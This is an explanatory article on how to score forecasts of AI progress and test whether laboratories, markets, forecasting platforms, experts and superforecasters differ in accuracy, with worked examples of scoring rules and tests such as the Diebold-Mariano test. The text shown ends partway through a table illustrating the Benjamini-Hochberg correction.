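# Testing whether institutions, markets and experts differ in how accurately they forecast AI progress

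## Who forecasts AI progress, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts of AI progress are claims about what AI systems will be able to do by some future time, or about the computing power, money and research behind them. They come from AI laboratories, government bodies, research institutes, prediction markets, forecasting websites, panels of specialists, and generalists with a record of being right. Their forecasts often differ, and people who plan around them want to know whether some kinds of sources are more accurate than others. Testing this requires scoring each forecast against what happened, comparing the scores, and judging whether the difference is larger than luck would produce.

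### The kinds of forecaster

OpenAI made a typical laboratory forecast in October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, its leadership named September 2026 as the date by which it would have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern, and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. The Information called this a "very specific prediction" at the time, while OpenAI calls the intern a goal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached that goal. Both descriptions are fair, which makes laboratory forecasts awkward to judge. The organisation that names the date also works towards it, and in this case it decided whether it had succeeded.

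Government bodies sometimes publish scenarios, which are looser than forecasts. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK Government Office for Science released in June 2026, describes five ways AI could develop by 2030 and updates a set the office first developed in 2023. It is meant to let officials test their policies against different futures.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an independent institute, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how well large language models predict real events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (autumn 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger fitted a straight line to the best models' scores and extended it. The extended line reaches the level of superforecasters, who are generalists with proven forecasting records, in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

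Prediction markets and forecasting platforms both combine many opinions into one number, but in different ways. On markets such as Polymarket and Manifold, people trade contracts. For example, a contract might pay $1 if any AI model scores above 90% on some benchmark by December. If it trades at 62 cents, the market's probability is about 62%, and anyone who thinks that is too low can buy the contract and hope to profit. Traders who stake more move the price more.

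A forecasting platform collects predictions without trading. Metaculus, the best-known one, asks each participant for a probability or a distribution and publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, using a method described in its *Scores FAQ*. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from the site, on topics such as benchmark records, computing power per dollar and numbers of research papers. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the site's performance. The term "market" can also include platforms, as in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to questions from both Metaculus and Polymarket.

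Organisers choose experts for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record, and superforecasters for their forecasting record, which need not involve AI. The 39 superforecasters whom Karger and colleagues recruited had earned their records on a range of geopolitical questions.

One person can belong to several of these groups. A researcher at a laboratory, for example, may answer an expert survey and also trade on Manifold. Prieto reports that the forecasters for a series of AI questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 were a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety experts, so the results can't be attributed to either group alone. Information also flows between sources. Metaculus hides its combined forecast at the start of many tournament questions because copying it would earn a decent score. Comparing experts with a platform therefore usually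 means comparing two ways of selecting people and combining their forecasts, and some of the same people, using the same information, may be in both groups.

### What a forecast must state before anyone can score it

A probability for a yes/no event is the easiest forecast to score. Scoring "70% that some model passes 90% on this benchmark by 31 December" requires only a resolution, meaning a ruling on whether the event happened. A full distribution is nearly as easy to score. A forecaster who assigns probabilities across all possible benchmark results has stated how surprising each would be, so the forecast can be scored once the actual result is known.

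A single-number forecast is harder to judge because its meaning can be unclear. If a forecaster says the record will stand at 75, she could mean the average of the outcomes she imagines, the midpoint that she expects the truth to exceed half the time, or the likeliest value. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that this matters because different error measures can favor different forecasters. He simulated 100,000 daily prices of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters: a statistician who knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true mean, an optimist who always says 5, and a pessimist who always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97, and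 the optimist does best when error is measured relative to the forecast.

A forecaster minimizes her expected squared error by reporting the mean of her distribution and her expected absolute error by reporting the median, and the two are far apart when the distribution is lopsided. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the error measure in advance or asking them for a named quantity such as the median. This matters for AI because a forecaster who thinks a milestone is probably near but possibly very distant will have a mean date well after her median.

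Forecasts of dates have this problem too, and their targets are often ambiguous. OpenAI's "by September 2026" carried no probability. If the company succeeds, it earns a very good score if it meant 90% but only the score of a coin toss if it meant 50%, so the result depends on the probability the scorer assumes. The Information reported the original promise as AI that does research "on the level of a research intern", and two judges could reasonably disagree about whether a system meets that description. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of November 2026 is easier to score because a public leaderboard can settle it and it comes with an interval, though an analyst would still have to assume how the probability is spread within that interval.

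Scenarios are the hardest kind of forecast to score. *AI Scenarios 2030* describes its five futures as "plausible and stretching", and the real 2030 may well resemble parts of several. To score a scenario, someone would first have to break it into events with clear resolutions and assign a probability to each, so the resulting forecast would be partly their own.

### Three scoring rules

Most comparisons rest on one of three formulas. Each produces a loss, so lower is better.

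The Brier score applies to yes/no questions. With f for the forecast probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not),

Brier = (f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives the model a 70% chance of passing the benchmark. The loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. The average loss over all questions is the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always answers 50%. Because squared probabilities are hard to read, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, convert the Brier score to an index equal to (1 − √Brier) × 100%, which gives those two forecasters 100% and 50%.

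The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred:

Log loss = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

The same 70% forecast has a logarithmic score of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the model passes and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it fails. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A wrong 99% forecast scores 4.6 and a wrong 99.9% forecast scores 6.9, but raising a correct forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by less than 0.01. A single wrong 100% forecast scores infinity, which makes the forecaster's average infinite too. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports a solar flare forecast whose mean logarithmic score is infinite. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also flips the sign, so higher scores are better there. For a distribution over a continuous quantity, the height of the probability curve at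 the outcome replaces the probability in the formula.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for numerical quantities. Write F(x) for the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome being x or less, and y for the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. In effect the formula asks, for every threshold x, "will the result be x or lower?", takes the Brier score of each answer, and adds them up. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark record will be either 60 or 80, with equal probability, and it turns out to be 70. Between 60 and 80 her F(x) is 0.5, so every threshold in that range contributes 0.25, and 20 points at 0.25 make a CRPS of 5. A flat prediction of 60 would have scored 10, because for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error. Unlike the logarithmic score, it gives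 credit for landing close.

### Why the rule should be proper

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines S(P, Q) as the expected loss from announcing P while believing Q, so a rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P. The Brier, logarithmic and CRPS rules are all strictly proper.

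Plenty of sensible-looking rules fail. One candidate in the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) is the absolute gap between probability and outcome. Take someone who believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected absolute loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% gives 0.30. The rule pays her to exaggerate. For the Brier score, with true belief p and report q, the expected loss is

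p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p, so reporting anything other than what she believes worsens her expected score.

Even a proper scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts if scores are averaged over the wrong period. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, and it illustrates the problem with a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the moment of resolution, a forecaster could start near 100%, score well if the landing came early, and lower the forecast later if it didn't. Metaculus therefore includes the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date in the average, with a score of zero. Nearly every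 question about whether AI will do something by a given year can also resolve yes early but no only at the deadline.

Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose two people each answer ten questions and lean the right way on nine. One puts 99.9% on their favored answer every time, and the other puts 70%. The bold forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, where lower is better. The cautious forecaster has the better average logarithmic score, 0.44 against 0.69, because that rule heavily penalizes the one wrong answer given at 99.9%. Anyone comparing sources should choose the rule before looking at the results.

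### Calibration, and telling likely from unlikely

A forecaster's average loss measures two abilities together, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the events given an 80% probability should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

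In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 40 resolve yes. Ana gives every question a 40% probability. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve yes, and her Brier score is 0.24. Ben splits the questions into two groups of 50, giving 80% to each question in the first and 0% to each in the second. Forty questions in the first group and none in the second resolve yes, so he is just as well calibrated as Ana, and he scores 0.08. Chen uses the same groups but gives 60% and 20%. He discriminates as well as Ben but hedges too much, and he scores 0.12.

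Statisticians write this as

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty, here 0.24, is the loss from always stating the overall frequency. Ben's discrimination lowers his loss by 0.16, to 0.08. Chen discriminates equally well, but his miscalibration adds 0.04, so his loss is 0.12. According to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), statisticians agree on what the three terms mean but have argued for half a century over how to compute them. Separating the terms is still useful when two sources have the same score, because one may be poorly calibrated while the other discriminates poorly. Miscalibration is much easier to correct, since anyone who noticed Chen's habit could stretch his probabilities to match Ben's.

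### The same questions, and something to beat

The p(1 − p) term in the expected Brier loss depends only on the question, so it remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability. She averages a loss of 0.25 on 50–50 questions and just under 0.05 on questions where the answer is 95% certain. Two sources that answered different questions can therefore differ fivefold in average loss with no difference in skill. *An IRT forecasting model* makes the same criticism of mean Brier scores in general, because they shift with the events a person chooses to forecast.

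On numerical AI questions on Metaculus, forecasts from the mixed pool of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged a logarithmic score of 1.766, where higher is better. The site averaged 0.701 in the later tournament and 2.17 across all its numerical questions. These averages don't establish that the mixed pool was better than the tournament crowd, because the questions were different and the pool's average rests on only 11 of them. Prieto suggests that the site's tournament average may be lower than its overall average because the tournament questions were harder, or because they attracted fewer or less careful forecasters. The averages don't show which explanation is right.

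A clean comparison uses only questions that both sources answered at about the same date, since a later forecaster has seen more news. Where that is impossible, analysts adjust for difficulty. For questions from prediction sites, Bastani and colleagues estimate difficulty from how badly the site's crowd did. For questions drawn from data series, they fit a model that assigns one number to each forecaster and one to each question, choosing the numbers that together best reproduce the losses. Such adjustments require forecasters to be linked by shared questions, either directly or through other forecasters. Superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024. GPT-4.5, then the top-ranked language model, came out in February 2025 and answered none of the same questions, so the two are compared entirely through models that came in between.

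A forecaster's loss can be judged against a baseline, which is a forecast that takes no insight. The usual measure is the share of the baseline's loss that the forecaster removes, 1 − (loss ÷ baseline loss). A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench removes 68% of the baseline's loss. But that baseline is easy to beat. In a tournament that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes/no questions resolved no. Someone who knew only that and answered 20% to every question would have scored 0.16, removing 36% of the baseline's loss.

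For quantities that change over time, the natural baselines are "no change" and a continuation of the trend. Suppose a benchmark record was 40 last year and is 55 now, a laboratory predicts 66 for next year, and the result is 72. The laboratory missed by 6. Assuming no change gives 55, a miss of 17, while continuing the trend gives 70, a miss of 2. Most measures in the field have been rising, so beating "no change" proves very little, and the trend is the more important baseline. However, the trend baseline depends on which line someone chooses to fit. Bastani and colleagues got November 2026 when they fitted their trend to the two kinds of question in their benchmark combined. They also fitted it to each kind separately and got June 2026 for one and March 2026 for the other.

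### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

Even on identical questions, two equally good sources will almost never have the same average loss, because one will have been luckier. Statistical testing starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may or may not contradict. In tests of accuracy, the null hypothesis is usually that the two sources have the same expected loss and that any gap in the sample is due to chance.

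The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference (the null hypothesis). By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In the 2024 ForecastBench results, superforecasters averaged 0.096 and the general public 0.121, with p below 0.001. Two language models averaged 0.123 and 0.126 on a much larger set of questions, with p = 0.096, so the difference between them was not significant. This p-value does not mean there is a 9.6% chance that the two models are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are.

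A confidence interval gives a range for the size of the gap. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Every quarter, Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters with a team of AI forecasting programs. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the programs did worse. In the second quarter of 2025, the programs scored −20.0 over 93 shared questions, with an interval from −28.6 to −11.4. Zero is well outside that interval, so the difference is significant. In the last quarter of 2024, they scored −8.9, with an interval from −18.8 to 1.0. That interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes −18, so the programs could still have been much less accurate.

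The intervals also cover only the kinds of error that the calculation allows for. The interval around November 2026, the projected date for language models to match superforecasters, assumes a linear trend, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not stay linear as the models get close.

Forecasts can show no significant bias overall and still be biased on particular subjects. Prieto tested whether the Metaculus tournament forecasts tended to predict faster or slower AI progress than actually occurred. With all the questions pooled, he could not reject the hypothesis of no bias at the 5% level. Split by subject, the forecasts were too low on benchmark performance and too high on computing power and numbers of papers. These errors largely cancelled out when the questions were pooled.

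## Testing whether two forecasters are equally accurate

Two forecasters are equally accurate in the statistical sense if they have the same expected loss, meaning that their average losses would match over an unlimited number of similar questions. A test estimates how large a gap luck alone would produce between their average losses on the questions they answered.

The calculation starts from the loss difference on each question, which is one forecaster's loss minus the other's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give an example from a benchmark that compares AI programs with Polymarket prices. The market gives an event a 60% chance, a program gives it 80%, and the event happens. The market's Brier score is 0.16 and the program's is 0.04, so the difference is 0.12 in the program's favor. Subtracting question by question removes a lot of noise, because a surprising outcome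 tends to raise both losses and the shared part cancels.

A made-up example will serve for all the tests below. Forecasters A and B give probabilities for the same ten yes/no questions about AI. On the first question A says 65%, B says 85%, and the event happens, so A loses 0.1225, B loses 0.0225, and the difference is 0.10. A positive difference means that A did worse. In the order of the questions, the ten differences are

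0.10, −0.05, 0.20, 0.00, −0.10, 0.15, 0.05, −0.02, 0.12, −0.15

Their mean is 0.03, so B is ahead. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference, E(d), is zero.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) introduced the standard test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate. The test works with almost any loss function, including those that penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. It also allows the two forecasters' errors to be correlated with each other and over time.

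First, take the mean of the n loss differences, d̄. In the example n is 10 and d̄ is 0.03.

Second, measure how much the differences vary around that mean:

γ₀ = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

For the ten questions γ₀ is 0.01158.

Third, allow for correlation between differences that are close together in time. The quantity that does this is the long-run variance,

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γⱼ is the covariance between differences j places apart, computed like γ₀ but with the product of two deviations in place of one deviation squared. The letter h stands for how many steps ahead the forecasts look. If each question resolves before the forecasters answer the next one, h is 1, the bracket is empty and ω² is just γ₀.

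Fourth, divide the mean by its estimated standard error:

DM = √n × d̄ / ω

With h = 1, the statistic for the ten questions is 3.162 × 0.03 / 0.1076 = 0.88. When n is large and the null hypothesis is true, this statistic follows the standard normal distribution, which falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. A value of 0.88 corresponds to a p-value of 0.38.

Ten is not large, though, and in small samples the test finds differences too easily. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction with two parts. One shrinks the statistic:

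corrected DM = √(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) × d̄ / ω

The other compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal, so the statistic must be larger to be significant. For the ten questions, the square root becomes √9, the statistic falls to 0.84 and the p-value rises to 0.42.

Anyone who has taken a statistics course has probably met this number under another name. The paired t statistic is d̄ divided by s/√n, where s² is the sum of squared deviations divided by n − 1. Since γ₀ is the same sum divided by n, s² equals nγ₀/(n − 1). Substituting,

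t = √n × d̄ / √(nγ₀/(n − 1)) = √(n − 1) × d̄ / √γ₀

The right-hand side is the corrected Diebold-Mariano statistic with h = 1. For forecasts that don't overlap in time, the corrected test is the same as the paired t-test.

The t version also gives a 95% interval directly. The standard error is 0.113/√10 = 0.036, so the interval is 0.03 ± 2.26 × 0.036, or from −0.05 to 0.11. In the 2024 ForecastBench results, superforecasters beat the general public by 0.025. The interval here is wide enough to include a gap four times that size in B's favor or twice that size in A's. Ten questions give the test little power. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a program with a true edge of 0.02 over market prices would need about 350 resolved predictions to have an 80% chance of showing it.

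### Forecasts that overlap in time

The extra covariance terms in the long-run variance matter when forecasters answer a new question before the last one has resolved. Suppose two sources publish a forecast every month of where a benchmark record will stand in six months. A surprising model release in June throws off every forecast made from January to May, so the five errors count the same surprise five times. Even for the best possible forecasts made h steps ahead, errors can be correlated up to h − 1 steps apart, so Diebold and Mariano include covariances only up to that lag.

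Estimates of those covariances from a handful of questions are unreliable, as the ten differences show. Suppose A and B had been forecasting two steps ahead. High and low values in the list tend to alternate by chance, so γ₁ is negative, at −0.00553. The long-run variance falls to 0.01158 − 0.01106 = 0.00052, which raises the corrected statistic to 3.53 and lowers the p-value to about 0.006. Changing only h has turned B's lead from unremarkable to highly significant. At three steps ahead, the estimated variance is −0.00132, so the statistic can't be computed, because it requires the square root of the variance.

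In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated how often the variance estimate is negative. For forecasts six steps ahead, this happened in about 20% of samples of 16 and more than 40% of samples of 8. Diebold and Mariano, who expected the problem to be rare, had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the difference automatically significant. In the worst simulated cases, testing at the 10% level with that rule produced a significant difference between equally accurate forecasters almost half the time.

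For overlapping forecasts, the version of the test in Coroneo and Iacone (2015), *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, is a better option. It estimates the long-run variance from the slow swings in the series, with a formula that can't give a negative number, and uses stricter cut-offs. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, its false-positive rate stayed below 12% at the 10% level, except that one of its two settings did worse with eight strongly correlated forecasts at long horizons. On the ten questions, it gives a statistic of 1.43 against a cut-off of 2.78 (p ≈ 0.23). When forecasts don't overlap, it misses more real differences than the ordinary corrected test, so Harvey and colleagues recommend the ordinary test for forecasts a single step ahead.

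Many AI forecasts overlap in this way because questions opened in the same month resolve at different times over the following years. They also don't form a series with a single value of h. The paired t-test is easy to run on them, but it treats each question as independent evidence.

### A test of forecasts, not models

In his retrospective *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012; journal version 2015) complains that economists had mostly used his test for the wrong purpose. He illustrates the intended use with US inflation forecasts. A survey of professional forecasters has a mean squared error of 1.80, a forecast derived from bond prices has 1.92, and the test helps assess whether the survey is more accurate or just luckier. It needs only the two sets of errors, however the forecasts were produced, and Diebold lists surveys, prediction markets and expert judgment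 among the sources it can handle. The test is therefore well suited to comparing a laboratory with a forecasting platform, since neither has a formula that could be written down.

Diebold objects to using tests of forecast accuracy to choose between statistical models. Researchers would fit two models to the first part of a historical record, use each to "predict" the rest, and test the difference in errors. He argues that this wastes information if the aim is to find out which model describes the data better, because methods that use the whole record do that more efficiently. He accepts that such exercises can still help researchers learn how well different methods would have predicted in the past.

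Not everyone accepts the complaint. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2006), Giacomini and White point out that a correct model can still forecast badly if it has many parameters and little data to estimate them from. Someone choosing a method for next year's forecasts cares about the errors it will make, and errors on held-out data are direct evidence about those.

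If a straight line through past benchmark scores gives more accurate forecasts of AI progress than a panel of experts, that shows only that the line did better on those questions. It doesn't follow that progress is linear, or that the experts misunderstand its causes. A line published in 2024 also differs from one drawn today through the scores up to 2024, because whoever draws it today already knows the later scores and may have picked the starting date or the shape of the curve to match them.

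Diebold's test makes one substantial assumption, that the loss differences have a constant mean, a constant variance and a stable pattern of correlation. He thinks this is often close enough to true, partly because shocks that affect both forecasters cancel out in the difference, and he recommends plotting the differences to check. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the standard test can lose power when the expected loss difference drifts over time.

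### Sign, permutation and bootstrap tests

The t-test assumes that the average loss difference is roughly normally distributed. That may be wrong when there are few questions or when the loss is occasionally very large. Three common alternatives each model chance in a different way.

The sign test counts the questions on which each forecaster was closer, ignoring ties. Of the ten questions, B was closer on five, A was closer on four, and one was tied. The null hypothesis is that each forecaster is equally likely to win any given question. Every possible split of nine questions is at least as uneven as 5–4, so p = 1. A very bad forecast counts as only one loss, which makes the sign test attractive for logarithmic scores.

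A forecaster can win more questions than another and still be less accurate. Suppose each event in a set has a 95% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 95% while another always says 99%. The second is closer whenever the event happens, so she wins 95% of the questions. But her expected Brier score is worse, at 0.0491 against 0.0475, because it penalizes her more heavily for the few events that don't happen. Counting wins therefore rewards exaggerated forecasts, as an improper scoring rule does.

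The published ForecastBench results of 2024 compare forecasters both by average score and by the share of questions on which one did better than another. On the full set of 1,000 questions, GPT-4 Turbo did better than the leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 43%. If the questions were independent and there were no ties, a sign test on that split would give a p-value far below 0.001, yet Karger and colleagues report p = 0.096 for the gap in average score. The questions aren't independent, since half of them combine pairs of questions from the other half, and ties would also push the share below 50%. Still, the share and the average score measure different things, and a reader who saw only the 43% might overestimate Claude's lead.

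A permutation test keeps the sizes of the differences in loss. If A and B are interchangeable, then which of them got which loss on each question was random. Swapping their losses on a question flips the sign of the difference. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs, and the analyst computes the mean difference for each pattern. In the example, 472 of these means are at least as far from zero as the observed mean of 0.03, so p = 472/1,024 = 0.46.

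This test doesn't require normally distributed differences or a large sample, so it is a good default for a small set of separate questions. Its null hypothesis is somewhat stronger than equal expected loss, because it requires positive and negative differences of each size to be equally likely. With five questions, there are only 32 possible patterns of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Even if B won all five, the result would not be significant at the 5% level.

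The bootstrap simulates drawing new questions. A computer draws ten differences at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, takes their mean, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the means indicates how much the average would vary from one set of questions to another. For the ten questions, the standard error is 0.034 and the middle 95% of the means runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.10. This range is slightly narrower than the t interval because the simple bootstrap does not account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only ten values. The t interval is safer with fewer than twenty or thirty questions.

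The bootstrap is especially useful for complicated scores. The overall score on ForecastBench is the average of two averages, one over questions from data series and one over questions from prediction sites. In the comparison with humans, the first average included 422 forecasts and the second only 76, so each prediction-site forecast counted more than five times as much as a data-series forecast. No textbook t-test fits that score directly, but a computer can recalculate the score for every bootstrap sample. Karger and colleagues obtained their p-values by bootstrapping differences in this score.

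A bootstrap also lets the analyst choose what to redraw. ForecastBench included questions from data series at several horizons, including 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Whether a price rises over 90 days is closely related to whether it rises over 180 days, but redrawing individual forecasts treats these outcomes as independent. Redrawing whole questions, with all their horizons, keeps related outcomes together and usually gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

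### When accuracy depends on the kind of question

Two forecasters can have the same average loss even when one is more accurate in some situations and the other in others. Giacomini and White developed a test for such differences. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero, given what the analyst knows when the forecasts are made. If the null hypothesis is true, nothing known in advance helps predict which forecaster will do better next time.

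Suppose questions 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9 of the ten are about benchmark scores and the other five are about computing power. The mean difference is 0.11 on the benchmark questions, so B did better on them, and −0.05 on the computing questions, so A did better on those. The two partly cancel, so the mean difference over all ten questions is 0.03.

The test multiplies each loss difference by one or more conditions known in advance, and measures how far the averages of those products are from zero. With Z for the list of products on a question, Z̄ for its average over n questions and Ω for the average of ZZ′, the statistic is

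W = n × Z̄′ Ω⁻¹ Z̄

When the conditions sort questions into two groups, the test is easy to do by hand. Each group contributes the square of the sum of its loss differences, divided by the sum of their squares, and the test statistic is the total of the two. The benchmark group gives 0.55² / 0.0873 = 3.47 and the computing group gives 0.25² / 0.0375 = 1.67, for a total of 5.13. With two groups, the 5% cut-off from the chi-squared distribution is 5.99, and p is about 0.08, which is not significant but is well below 0.42. The cut-off is accurate only for large samples, so with five questions in each group the result is only suggestive.

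If the null hypothesis is rejected, Giacomini and White propose regressing past loss differences on the conditions, using the result to predict the next difference, and choosing the forecaster with the lower predicted loss. In the example, that means using B for benchmarks and A for computing power. This may well be more useful to a planner than knowing who is better overall. Prieto found that forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power, which suggests that the subject of a question could affect which forecaster is more accurate.

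The test can only find patterns in the conditions the analyst chooses. It may miss a real difference if the analyst omits an important condition, and including many irrelevant ones makes a difference harder to detect. The condition must also be known beforehand. "Questions where AI progress turned out faster than expected" doesn't qualify, because nobody could have used it to choose a forecaster. It is also unfair to try several groupings and report the one with the smallest p-value, because of the multiple comparisons problem.

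### Another draw of people, or another draw of questions

Every test so far has treated the questions as the sample and A and B as fixed, so the uncertainty is about how A and B would do on new questions. When experts are compared with superforecasters, the result often also depends on who happened to take part.

Suppose the same ten loss differences came from two panels of 50 people, where everyone answered every question and a panel's loss is the average of its members' losses. Panel B's average loss is still 0.03 lower. An analyst can compute each person's average loss and compare the 50 averages from one panel with the 50 from the other. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 in each panel, the standard error of the gap is 0.05 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.01, which gives t = 3.0 and p = 0.003. The test across questions, using the same forecasts, still gives t = 0.84 and p = 0.42.

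Both calculations are right. The test across people shows that group B would very probably have won again if the organisers had recruited a different 100 people from the same two pools and given them the same ten questions. The test across questions shows that group B could easily lose its lead on ten different questions. Perhaps group B shared a hunch that AI progress would be fast, and that hunch happened to be right for most of these ten questions. New recruits from the same pool would share the hunch, so adding more people would make the first p-value smaller but provide almost no evidence about whether the hunch will be right next time.

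A gap can also be significant across questions but not across people. Two panels of only three people each might answer the same 400 questions, with average losses of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.27 for the members of panel A and 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 for those of panel B. The gap between the panels is again 0.03. If the loss differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 across the 400 questions, the standard error is 0.01 and p = 0.003, so panel B would probably beat panel A on new questions. Across people, p = 0.39, because one weak forecaster accounts for most of the gap. The result is a good reason to hire panel B rather than panel A, but very weak evidence that B's kind of forecaster is better than A's.

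A model that includes both kinds of variation can deal with the two together. It describes each person's loss on each question as a sum:

loss = overall average + group + person + question + (group × question) + remainder

The person term represents differences in skill between individuals. The question term represents difficulty, which cancels out when both groups answer the same questions. The group × question term represents hunches shared within a group, which make some questions suit one group more than the other. Statisticians treat the person and group × question terms as random draws, so both contribute to the uncertainty in the gap between groups. For the panels of 50, adding the two variances gives a standard error of about √(0.010² + 0.036²) = 0.037. (This is a slight overestimate, since some of the remainder enters both parts.) The gap of 0.03 is therefore about 0.8 standard errors,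 which is far from significant. With 5,000 people in each panel, the standard error would still be about 0.036.

Like the model Bastani and colleagues fitted, this one adjusts for how hard the questions are when people answer different ones. That is useful for ForecastBench, where each superforecaster received 20 questions at random from a set of 200.

Many published comparisons avoid the issue by scoring one combined forecast for each group. Karger and colleagues, for example, score each group's median. Resampling questions then treats the group's membership as fixed, although different members would have produced a different median. Membership affects the median more in a small group. The general public's median came from an average of 49 answers per question, while the superforecasters' came from an average of 8 and sometimes as few as 3. To include this uncertainty, an analyst would have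 to resample the people, recompute the median and score it again. Even that would be only approximate, because the superforecasters saw and discussed one another's forecasts halfway through, so they are not independent draws.

The number of people in a study can therefore be a misleading measure of how much it has tested. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and related trends. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, and these questions cover bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. A test across people has a sample of 169, but a test of whether the result would carry over to new questions has a sample of only 38, and a test limited to AI has an even smaller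 one.

A laboratory that publishes a single forecast, or a market that shows a single price, has no members to resample, so only the test across questions is possible. The test's result applies to that laboratory or market. Conclusions about laboratories in general would require a sample of laboratories.

### Comparing many forecasters at once

At a 5% significance threshold, a test of two equally accurate forecasters will wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. Comparing every pair among seven kinds of source (laboratories, governments, independent institutes, prediction markets, forecasting platforms, experts and superforecasters) takes 21 tests. If all seven were equally accurate, those tests would still produce about one significant difference on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. They aren't independent, since a lucky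 streak for the superforecasters would affect six comparisons at once, but the chance is still roughly that large.

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 21 pairs, each p-value would have to be below 0.0024. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5%, but it makes real differences very hard to detect.

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a milder correction in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences that the analyst declares significant. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i/m. Then she finds the last position where the p-value is at or below its cut-off, and declares that comparison and every one above it significant. With ten invented comparisons, the eighth of which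 is A against B:

| Position | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 |

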